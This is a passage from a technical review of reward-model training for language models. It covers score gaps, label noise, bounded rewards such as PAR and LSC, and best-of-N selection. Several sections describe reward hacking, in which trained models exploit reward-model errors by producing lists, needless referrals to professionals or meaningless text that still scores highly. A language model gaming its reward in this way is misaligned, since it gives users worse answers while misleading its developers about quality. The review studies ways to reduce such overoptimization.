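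Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers underfit the reward model, using regularization to keep its scores well short of the infinite values that would fit the labels best. If they are right, the KL penalty works partly because the raw scores are too small to fit the labels, and training the reward model more thoroughly could weaken the penalty's effect even if its weight stayed the same.

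Their alternative is to maximize the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. If two answers are equally common and one always wins, the winner becomes 1.65 times as likely as the loser at a penalty weight of 1, and 148 times as likely at 0.1. The penalty stays effective, but the estimate is no more accurate. An answer that wins three out of three still counts as certain to win, even if its true rate is 80 percent. They tested the method only on small problems with a few fixed options.

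### One comparison against a thousand

An infinite fitted score can also go to the wrong answer. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare answer 1 with answer 2 a thousand times but with answer 3 only once. The fitted gap between answers 1 and 2 is close to its true value, but the gap between answers 1 and 3 is infinite, in favor of whichever answer wins their single comparison. Answer 3 has a 27 percent chance of winning, and if it does, it gets the highest score. A language model trained without a KL penalty would then always give answer 3.

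Using the win probability as the reward limits the damage but doesn't correct the ranking. With answer 2 as the reference and a penalty weight of 1, PAR multiplies the ratio of answer 3's probability to answer 1's by about 1.3, compared with the starting model. With raw scores, that factor would be infinite. Best-of-N picks answer 3 with either reward.

More data doesn't necessarily help if some pairs remain rare. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer problem in which the best fit has at least a 9 percent chance of an arbitrarily large error on new comparisons. In their construction, the rare pair has about a 37 percent chance of appearing exactly once, and when it does, the worse answer has a 27 percent chance of winning.

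The proposed remedy is iterative data smoothing. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction. Common pairs move the scores quickly, before their labels have changed much. For rare pairs, the labels drift toward 0.5 before the scores have moved far, so the gap between the scores stays near zero.

Stopping after one gradient step also limits the effect of rare pairs. Starting from equal scores, one step gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example with an upset, answer 1 would have a net total of about 461 and answer 3 would have 1, so answer 1 would still rank first. But this rule favors answers that labelers compared often. An answer with 600 wins out of 1,000 (a net total of 200) would score higher than one with 100 wins out of 100 (a net total of 100).

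*Iterative Data Smoothing* tests the method on reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters and treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the smoothed version kept improving on held-out comparisons. When a small language model was trained against the ordinary reward model, its true score fell within a few thousand steps, but it kept rising with the smoothed one. These experiments sampled their labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they don't test the method on human preferences that don't follow the formula.

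The smoothed scores still depend on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the method, the only stable end point is a score gap of zero with every label at 0.5. Accurate gaps appear earlier, after the scores of common pairs have settled and before their labels have drifted. In the experiments, the developers chose the stopping point by measuring the loss on a separate set of comparisons.

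### Label errors cap the measurable gap

Mistakes in the labels limit how large a gap direct comparisons can show. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, an answer with a true win rate of p appears to win at a rate of

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With 5 percent flips, even an answer that always deserves to win appears to win only 95 percent of the time. The largest gap that direct comparisons can support is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94:

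| True gap | Observed win rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.843 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 0.948 | 2.90 |
| 8 | 0.950 | 2.94 |

The errors also make small differences harder to detect. With them, distinguishing true win rates of 0.99 and 0.999 takes about 12,400 comparisons per rate instead of 1,050.

A developer who knew the exact error rate could correct for it, but near the cap the correction is extremely sensitive to small changes in that rate. An observed win rate of 0.948 implies a true gap of 5.4 if 4.8 percent of labels flip, 6.1 if 5 percent flip, and infinity if 5.2 percent flip.

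A surprising label may reflect a real preference rather than a mistake. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to the other. If 5 percent of people really prefer the weaker answer, the correct gap is 2.94. Under this definition, a large gap means that people agree about which answer is better, but it is little evidence of how much better that answer is. The gap can be enormous even when two answers differ only by a small typo, if everyone notices it.

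Some developers deliberately cap the score gap with label smoothing, which replaces the hard labels of 1 and 0 with softer ones such as 0.95 and 0.05. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline for training reward models. With labels of 0.95 and 0.05, the best-fitting gap for a pair in which the same response always wins is 2.94, the same as if 5 percent of the hard labels were flipped at random. Smoothing keeps the best-fitting gap finite, but the developer's choice of 0.95 then determines how large the gaps can get.

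### Chains of closer comparisons

Comparing answers of similar quality can extend the scale beyond this cap. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and B beats C at the same rate. In the Bradley-Terry model, raw-score gaps add and odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent of the time. A chain of four such comparisons implies odds of 6,561 to 1 between the first and last answers, and a raw-score gap of 8.8.

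For large gaps, chaining also takes far fewer comparisons than direct measurement. Measuring a gap of 8.8 through four links takes about 1/37 as many comparisons in total for the same precision. Label errors shrink the measured gap across each link, but they don't put a fixed cap on the chain's total. With 5 percent of labels flipped and no correction, the four links appear to add up to 7.3 instead of 8.8.

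Preference data can distinguish between excellent answers with few labels if labelers compare them with other excellent answers. Distinguishing an answer with a raw score of 6 from one with a raw score of 8 takes about 4,800 comparisons per answer against a reference that scores 0, but only about 15 per answer against a reference that scores 7. Switching to the stronger reference adds evidence only if labelers make new comparisons against it. Comparing the two answers directly with each other takes about 11 labels.

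A chain of comparisons gives the right total score gap only if the gaps between neighboring responses add. Preferences can run in a circle, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If the favorite in each pair wins 90 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. The gaps can also fail to add, less severely, when labelers judge one pair mainly on accuracy and another mainly on style.

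Even when preferences contain no circles, the implied odds depend on the formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in the 1920s that uses the normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. Both models can exactly match a 90 percent win rate at each link, but across two links Thurstone's model predicts a 99.5 percent win rate, while Bradley-Terry predicts 98.8 percent. Across four links, Thurstone's model predicts one loss in about 7 million comparisons, while Bradley-Terry predicts one in 6,562. Checking either prediction directly would require the lopsided comparisons that the chain was supposed to replace.

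### The scale inside the network

A reward model calculates its score from a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. Apart from a constant, the raw score is

r = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where h is the hidden state, w is the weights of the output layer, and θ is the angle between them. The vertical bars mean length, or norm. A score can therefore rise because the hidden state points in a better direction or simply because it gets longer.

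Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the length of w stays close to 1 during training, while the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers move apart. With a length of 1, a score gap of 8 requires hidden states at least 8 units apart. They argue that excessive variation in hidden-state lengths is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar data. They call this failure over-optimization, but they mean overfitting in the reward model itself, before anyone trains a language model against it.

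To reduce the variation, Hong and colleagues add a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. The penalty doesn't directly cap the gaps between scores, since 8 and −8 sum to zero. Reward models trained with it still agreed better than ordinary ones with a gold reward model, both on new prompts and on answers from unfamiliar language models. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against each kind of reward model. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. They suggest that the ordinary model gives a poor training signal at high scores, where hidden-state vectors tend to be long.

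On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the strongest penalty in an 8-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 percent but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9 percent, so overall accuracy barely changed. Explicitly normalizing hidden-state length did worse than ordinary training in every setting where Hong and colleagues tested agreement with the gold model. Hidden-state length therefore seems to carry some useful information about quality, even though its variation also makes scores less reliable.

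The distance between hidden states also affects how much a reward model learns from each pair. Xie and colleagues show that the size of the output layer's gradient is exactly the prediction error (1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins) multiplied by the distance between the two answers' hidden states. They derive an upper limit of the same form for the rest of the network. Pairs with similar hidden states therefore produce weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. This is a problem for chains because comparisons between closely matched answers are the most informative, but may have little influence on training if the answers' hidden states are also close.

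Their method, NormBT, gives more weight to pairs with similar hidden states. It compares the distance between each pair's hidden states with a running average, because the overall scale of the hidden states can drift in training. With models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, they report gains of over 5 percent on RewardBench, another test of reward models, in the reasoning category, where many pairs differ by a single mistake. These gains are in how often the model ranks a pair correctly, which can improve without its score gaps becoming more accurate.

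## Training experiments that squash the score

If preference data barely determines how large a very high score is, training that mostly ignores its size should lose little and might avoid some errors. Two research groups tested this by training language models on squashed scores. Wang and colleagues compared the log win probability (LSC) with raw scores at equal divergence from the starting model and found that LSC did better throughout. Fu and colleagues compared the win probability (PAR) with raw scores and seven other methods, all with the same weak KL penalty. PAR came first, while LSC did far better than raw scores but ended slightly below the starting model on their main benchmark.

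### The log win probability at equal divergence

Wang and colleagues treat "good" as a yes-or-no property of an answer. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the starting model's good answers is proportional to

π₀(y) × P(good | y)

Raising the second factor, P(good | y), to the power 1/γ controls how strongly training favors good answers. By the reweighting formula, training with a KL penalty of weight γ produces the resulting distribution if the reward is log P(good | y). If a good answer is one that beats the reference, that reward is the log win probability. The derivation assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct, so it can't explain why the transform would protect against the model's errors, and only experiments can test whether it does.

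The experiments used Anthropic's public human comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each set was used to train a reward model, a T5-base network with 220 million parameters, and the other half was used for reinforcement learning. The language model, PaLM-2-XXS, is a small version of Google's PaLM 2. It was first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness answers, then trained for 20,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a critic and limits the size of each update.

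For the helpfulness reference, they drew 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained two small predictors, one for each. Assuming the scores were normally distributed, they estimated the 85th percentile for any prompt as the predicted mean plus about one predicted standard deviation.

They repeated each run with several penalty weights to compare models at the same divergence. For helpfulness, the weights ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC. LSC needs smaller weights because further divergence adds little reward once the reward saturates.

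Two judges compared the trained models with the starting model. One was a much larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data. With this judge, an answer counted as a win if its score beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other judge was a mid-sized PaLM 2 model, which picked the better of two answers. It compared each pair eight times in each order, and the majority vote decided the winner. Both judges preferred the LSC-trained models at every divergence tested.

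The T5-XXL test favors LSC somewhat, because it sets the threshold for helpfulness at the same percentile LSC uses as its reference. An answer far above the threshold counts no more than one just above it, so a model trained on raw scores gains nothing from scoring higher. Wang and colleagues report similar results at other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 comparison has no such threshold.

### What changed in the answers

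At similar divergence, the LSC-trained models had a narrower spread of rewards, with fewer very low and very high scores. Wang and colleagues interpret the missing high scores as less reward hacking. But LSC gives almost no reward for raising an already high score, so the spread would narrow even if every high score were accurate.

Training optimized the T5-base reward model's score, and the T5-XXL reward model provided a second score for comparison. When answers were grouped by T5-base score, their T5-XXL scores indicated that high T5-base scores exaggerated quality less after LSC training than after raw-score training. The difference was largest among the highest scores. Both models were trained on the same labels, though, so this comparison would miss any errors they both learned from those labels.

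LSC training also reduced two shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the answer. Training on raw scores produced more answers formatted as lists in the helpfulness runs, and more answers telling the user to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer in the harmlessness runs, than LSC training did. The harmlessness result is less convincing because the researchers identified the shortcut by looking for a dominant theme in the answers of a raw-score model, at a divergence of about 14 nats, and then searched all the models' answers for words from that theme. This method would miss a different shortcut that only the LSC model had learned.

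In an ablation on the helpfulness task, neither part of the transform helped by itself. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as expected, since subtraction alone doesn't change the optimal model. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference performed worse than using raw scores. The zero point is then the same for every prompt, which is too low for some prompts, where the reward saturates before the answers are good, and too high for others, where the transform has almost no effect.

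### Two rewards at once

When a model is trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, LSC has the further advantage that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. The researchers counted an answer as a win only if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both. Their baseline was the best-performing weighted sum of raw scores.

To separate this advantage from any protection against overoptimization, Wang and colleagues also tested best-of-N with up to 191 answers, which diverges from the starting model by only about 4.3 nats. The sum of log win probabilities beat the raw sum both there and in lightly trained models. They attribute these gains mostly to a better balance between the two goals, since little reward hacking occurs so close to the starting model. At higher divergence, models trained on the raw sum got worse with further training, and the gap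 between the two methods became much larger. Training on the raw sum pushed models toward extremely high harmlessness scores, and they then exploited the helpfulness reward model more to make up for the lost helpfulness.

### The win probability against other methods

Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and about 33,000 comparisons from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Their reward model ranked about 70 percent of held-out pairs correctly. They trained the language model with PPO for one pass through the prompts and compared PAR with several other ways of limiting the reward:

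- Mean-std scaling subtracts a running mean from the raw score and divides by a running standard deviation.
- The running clip keeps the raw score within one standard deviation of the running mean.
- Min-max scaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1, with a straight line between them.
- WARM leaves the score alone but averages the weights of five reward models.

The table shows results after one pass. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and is adjusted for answer length. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the answers against the starting model's, so 50 percent means no change. MT-Bench is a separate test that scores answers from 0 to 10.

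| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length relative to start | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Mean-std scaling | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

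Two other methods that change the reward model also scored 0.0 percent. One of them, ODIN, is designed to separate quality from length, but its answers were the longest of all, at 4.1 times the starting length.

A win rate of 0.1 percent means that training ruined the model. When a user asked for slides for a talk about computer chips in aerospace, a model trained on the raw score produced a meaningless jumble of ornate technical phrases, even as its raw score kept rising. This is clear evidence of overoptimization, but the model is a very weak baseline for judging PAR, because a developer who checked the answers would have stopped the run much earlier.

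LSC lost slightly to the starting model when the comparison controlled for length, but it won 53.8 percent of the time without that adjustment and scored higher on MT-Bench.

### Where the curve is steep

PAR worked almost as well with one reference answer as with ten. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without centering it on a reference, worked much worse than PAR with one reference. Centering also helped when Fu and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent, a steeper S-shaped curve. With Wang and colleagues' ablation, these results make the need for a reference the best-supported finding about squashing in training. It holds for three transforms, two families of language models and two datasets.

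The position of the sigmoid's steep part also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid three times as steep and shifted 3 points to the right, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the centered score. Its value is nearly 0 at the reference, so the model learned slowly at first, and reward hacking appeared later in the run. This curve has the same ceiling as PAR, but raising the centered score from 2 to 4 adds about 0.9 to the reward, compared with 0.1 under PAR, so training concentrates on scores where PAR is nearly flat.

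Capping raw scores at 5 also helped, lowering the final raw score and raising the win rate. Such a cap gives every answer above it the same score, and its strictness varies from prompt to prompt.

To see how long the protection lasts, Fu and colleagues continued training with the three best methods for a second pass. The win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high and fairly stable. This is PAR's strongest result against a good competitor, because PAR led min-max scaling by only four points after one pass.

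### Predicted preference above 0.8

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted probability of beating the starting model with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together up to a prediction of about 0.8. Above that, the relationship weakened and the predictions became less reliable.

A win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centered score of 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64 percent of its maximum slope. Fu and colleagues cite the finding in support of PAR, which limits how much the model can gain in the unreliable range, but the limit is loose. The reward can still rise by 0.2 above a score of 1.4, and at their penalty weight of 0.005, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 10¹⁷ in the best achievable model. PAR would therefore push the model hard toward scores above 1.4 even if they contained no information.

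Predictions as high as 0.8 come mainly from language models already trained against the reward model, so the 0.8 figure describes its accuracy on those models' answers. Its predictions for ordinary answers from other models could stay accurate above 0.8.

### Other language models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues used about 43,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, four language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. They compared PAR only with raw scores and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

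PAR's advantage was largest with PPO. On Gemma2-2B, the raw-score model's win rate gradually fell after about 10,000 steps, while PAR's kept improving and passed DPO's. On Gemma2-9B, the raw-score model's win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate also collapsed with raw scores but stayed above 60 percent with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores and PAR did about equally well.

These collapses differ from ordinary overoptimization, in which the optimizer exploits the reward model's errors and should end with a high score. On Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1, the raw score first rose while the win rate fell, as expected with overoptimization, but then the raw score collapsed too. A collapse in the score means that training has become unstable, and a smaller reward may help just by limiting the size of the updates.

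The results were weaker with GRPO, which has no critic:

| Model, trained with GRPO | Raw score | PAR | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | stable | stable | slightly lower at the end |
| Gemma2-9B | slight decline late in training | slight decline late in training | best at the end |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 84% | 81% | 77% |

On Llama 3.1, the PAR model's raw score kept rising while its win rate fell, so the sigmoid reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training on raw scores worked slightly better than squashing them. The researchers suggest that this model's earlier reasoning training makes it less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they did not test this.

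With A2C, an older algorithm that uses a critic, PAR prevented collapses on both Gemma models, though Gemma2-9B improved only modestly. PAR made no clear difference on Llama 3.1 or Qwen3-4B-Base, where DPO beat both rewards.

Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint. Training on the raw score usually produces a model about as good as PAR's best before quality declines. PAR mainly keeps the model good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

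They recommend stopping when the training reward levels off, because the win rate was still high at that point in their runs. But a win probability must level off near 1 whether quality is holding steady or falling. A developer who used only this curve could see where to stop but not how much damage further training was doing. Plotting the raw score or judging sample answers would show more.

The human evaluation can't show whether PAR is a better reward than the raw score, because it included no answers from models trained on the raw score. Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of answers and preferred the PAR-trained model in 70.0 and 71.5 percent of them, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 percent.

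### Why LSC did worse in the second study

Both studies found that LSC beats raw scores, but they differ on whether it prevents overoptimization, and the penalty weight probably explains much of that difference. In the helpfulness runs, Wang and colleagues used weights of at least 0.02 with LSC and 0.09 with raw scores, while Fu and colleagues used 0.005 for every method. The weights aren't perfectly comparable, because one reward model may spread its scores more widely than the other, but both models were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which puts their scores on roughly the same scale.

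Training length can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained on about 640,000 answers (20,000 steps with batches of 32), nearly 20 times as many as in one pass through the 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Their LSC models held up much longer under a stronger penalty.

Using the same penalty weight for both methods also favors PAR over LSC. PAR's reference is a set of ordinary answers from the starting model. LSC's reference is stronger, so LSC starts to flatten at a higher raw score. Below its reference, LSC gives nearly a full point of reward for each point of raw score, while PAR never gives more than a quarter of a point. At the same penalty weight, LSC therefore pushes the model harder at almost every score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the penalty weight, the size of the reward model, and the amount of preference data among the factors that determine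 when true quality peaks. A comparison at one weight can thus measure one method near its peak and another well past it.

### The ceiling or weaker optimization

Fu and colleagues argue that an upper limit on the reward helps the critic, whose errors would otherwise lead to overly large updates. Their own results show that a limit isn't enough. The shifted sigmoid has a fixed ceiling of 1 and still allowed reward hacking. The running clip is also bounded at every step, and its win rate was zero, but this is weaker evidence because its limit rises with the running mean as the model's scores rise.

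The bound on the variance of the critic's target doesn't help choose between bounded rewards either, because it applies equally to any reward between −1 and 1, including the shifted sigmoid. Mean-std scaling also counts against the critic explanation, because it destroyed the model even though it gives the critic moderate targets, typically within a few points of zero.

A simpler explanation is that the successful methods optimized less. Dividing a reward by 10 has the same effect on the best achievable model as multiplying the penalty weight by 10. Min-max scaling divides the raw score by the range of scores so far. If that range is 20 points, a penalty weight of 0.005 acts like a weight of 0.1 on raw scores. Mean-std scaling divides by the standard deviation. If that is 3 points, the equivalent weight is 0.015. Both methods are linear, so neither flattens near the top, but min-max scaling,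 which shrinks the reward more, reached 67 percent, while mean-std scaling reached 0.03 percent.

PAR shrinks the reward too, by an amount that depends on the score. Dividing the penalty weight by the sigmoid's slope gives the weight that would have the same local effect on raw scores:

| Centered score | Slope of the sigmoid | Equivalent penalty weight for raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
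| 2 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

PAR is therefore like raw-score training with a penalty weight that starts at four times the stated value and increases as the answers improve. The raw-score baseline had the weakest penalty at every score. Fu and colleagues report that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in raw-score training also reduced the raw score and improved the win rate. They cite this as part of their evidence for bounding the reward, but a larger penalty doesn't bound the reward, so the result is at least as good evidence for weaker optimization. They report no comparison between PAR and raw scores at equal divergence.

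The small effect under GRPO fits this explanation. In Fu and colleagues' version of GRPO, the KL penalty is a separate term, so group normalization cancels any uniform shrinking of the rewards and leaves only the sigmoid's uneven spacing to affect training. PAR gained 10 points on one model, lost 3 on another and made little difference on the other two. Fu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the missing critic instead. GRPO removes both the critic and the influence of the reward's size, so these runs can't separate the two explanations. The GRPO runs also used different learning rates and training lengths from the PPO runs.

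Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that squashing does more than weaken optimization, because they compared models at equal KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a stronger KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given divergence. If LSC had only acted like a stronger penalty, it should have matched raw scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but it outperformed them.

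LSC could have gained part of this advantage even with a perfect reward model. It uses more of the divergence on prompts with poor answers and less on prompts that already have excellent ones. This can raise the win rate, because improving a losing answer can add a win, while improving an answer that already wins adds nothing. The reduced shortcuts and the closer agreement between the two reward models suggest that LSC also limited overoptimization, though the evidence covers only one small language model and reward models of 220 million parameters.

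Win rates against the starting model also have a ceiling, so they barely rise when excellent answers get better. Neither study can therefore show how much useful information about the best answers the squashing removed.

### Win rates within a group

*Pref-GRPO* tests a bounded reward that never saturates. For each prompt, an image generator makes eight images, a judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The reward can't exceed 1, but the competing images come from the current model, so they improve during training. PAR's references, in contrast, come from the fixed starting model and are soon easy to beat.

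The experiments trained FLUX.1-dev, a public image generator, on 5,000 prompts. Training on raw scores from one reward model, HPSv2, made the images severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. Training on another, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark, and in both cases the score kept rising.

A control experiment separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a different judge. It keeps UnifiedReward's scores but converts them to win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, tests how well images follow their prompts, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as the evaluator:

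| Reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.62 |
| UnifiedReward, converted to win rates | 64.32 |
| Separate judge that compares pairs | 69.46 |

Converting the scores accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84-point improvement over raw scores. The rest came with the judge, a different model that sees both images at once. The conversion had a clearer effect on reward hacking, substantially reducing the drift toward dark images. For a developer who has only raw scores, the conversion is easy to add.

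*Pref-GRPO* attributes the hacking to illusory advantage, in which normalization inflates tiny score differences. That can't fully explain why converting the same scores to win rates helps, because those win rates depend only on rank and, like GOPO's values, can also exaggerate trivial differences.

Using win rates instead of raw scores reduces the influence of a single outlier. If one of eight images scores much higher than the others, which all score about the same, its normalized raw score is about 2.65. With win rates, the top image's normalized reward is always 1.53, so an image that the reward model badly overrates has less influence on the update. This may explain some of the improvement, although the paper doesn't test it.

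When the researchers randomly reversed 10 percent of the separate judge's decisions, the score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result with raw scores. Random reversals do less harm than a consistent preference for dark images because they don't all push the model in the same direction.

### A threshold that moves with the model

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which bounded reward would work best if the raw scores were exactly right. Their theory also applies to training, but they tested it on methods that steer a language model as it generates text, without changing its weights.

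If the reward must stay between 0 and a limit B, the best choice is provably a step that gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average raw score that the steered model achieves with that reward. The bound limits how much more likely one answer can become relative to another, and making any above-average answer more likely raises the average. Every such answer should therefore get the full increase, even when some of them really are better than others.

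The result depends on fixing the bound and the penalty weight in advance. In the paper's example, the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. With a penalty weight of 1 and raw scores of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one, training raises the neutral answer's probability to 23 percent. Replacing the scores with rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69 percent. Keeping the raw scores and cutting the penalty weight to a third would have exactly the same effect, so with only two answers, the new reward just strengthens the optimization.

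In practice, a sigmoid centered on the threshold replaces the step, since a small error in a score could otherwise switch the reward from 0 to B. The threshold is estimated from 10 sampled answers per prompt. With two 8-billion-parameter language models and two steering methods, this reward produced the highest average raw score in every reported setting. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers as good as or better than those from the unshaped reward in about 67 percent of comparisons.

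One experiment bears directly on whether a ceiling loses useful information. It compares the shaped reward with a hard cap and with a sigmoid centered on the average score of the sampled answers. These are the average raw scores for two steering methods, controlled decoding and reward-guided search, on the same dataset and language model:

| Reward | Controlled decoding | Reward-guided search |
|---|---|---|
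| None (starting model) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Hard cap | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Sigmoid centered on the sample average | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Sigmoid centered on the threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

With controlled decoding, the hard cap lost nearly all of the improvement over the starting model, but with reward-guided search it did slightly better than raw scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to ties, because the cap scores the best answers the same as acceptable ones. The reward model that guided the steering also scored the results, so the table shows how much the cap lowered the raw score, but not whether it lowered real quality. The GPT-4 comparisons might have helped to answer that if they had included the capped answers.

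## Search over fixed pools of answers, and the theory of error tails

Drawing more answers for best-of-N lowers true quality only if the top-ranked answers are worse, on average, than answers ranked somewhat below them. Applying a sigmoid to the scores does not affect whether this happens, because it preserves the ranking except where rounding creates ties. In theory, the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors and whether it makes them mostly on bad answers. In the largest set of public tests, drawing more answers usually helped, and all the failures were in code generation. A ceiling on the reward can limit the damage from very large errors in training, but not in best-of-N.

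### True quality at each rank

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower and any of the N could be the winner. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at quantile u, the average quality of the winner is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity along with HedgeTune, a method that uses validation data to decide how hard to search. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of failure on the same identity. The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so any strictly increasing transform of the scores leaves V(N) unchanged.

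Raising N moves the weight toward the top ranks. At N = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A defect there can determine the result while barely affecting a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Suppose answers in the bottom 90 percent of ranks are correct half the time, those between the 90th and 99th percentiles 80 percent of the time, and those in the top 1 percent only 30 percent of the time:

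| N | Weight above the 99th percentile | Winners that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 53% |
| 4 | 4% | 58% |
| 20 | 18% | 67% |
| 64 | 47% | 56% |
| 256 | 92% | 34% |

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't have more peaks and valleys than Q(u). If Q never falls, more draws never lower V(N). If Q rises and then falls, V(N) has a single peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another draw doesn't raise V(N).

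Another draw matters only if it beats the current best answer, so its value depends mostly on Q near quantile N/(N + 1). A defect in the top 0.1 percent of answers therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000, and a curve that is still rising at N = 32 may fall later.

### What a very high score reveals

Gui and colleagues explain why Q might fall by assuming that the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that true quality has an upper limit. A very high score can come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with a slightly larger one. The top ranks are reliable only if the slightly larger error is much rarer than the large one.

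For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, with a quality of 1, and half are incorrect, with a quality of 0. To score 10, a correct answer needs an error of 9 and an incorrect one an error of 10. This table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for three error distributions with a scale of 1:

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
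|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, larger errors become rare at an increasing rate, so a high enough score is plausible only for a correct answer. Best-of-N therefore keeps improving and approaches the best possible quality, although each further gain takes many more draws. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor with every point, so past a certain score, a higher score is no further evidence that an answer is correct, and quality levels off above the average.

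Student-t errors are heavy-tailed. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct. As N grows, the average quality of the best-of-N answer returns to that of a single random answer. In this example, the best N is 11 with three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with five, where the tail is lighter.

Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has the same effect, because those errors produce nearly all of the most extreme scores. The smaller the share, the larger N can be before quality declines.

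These results assume that errors are equally large on good and bad answers. If errors are larger on bad answers, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than picking at random. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1 is more likely to be correct, but at a score of 6, incorrect answers are about 1,500 times as common as correct ones, so with enough draws the highest-scoring answer is almost always wrong.

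Applying a sigmoid breaks the assumption that the error adds independently to true quality, but it leaves Q(u), and therefore all these outcomes, unchanged.

### Simulations, math problems and code

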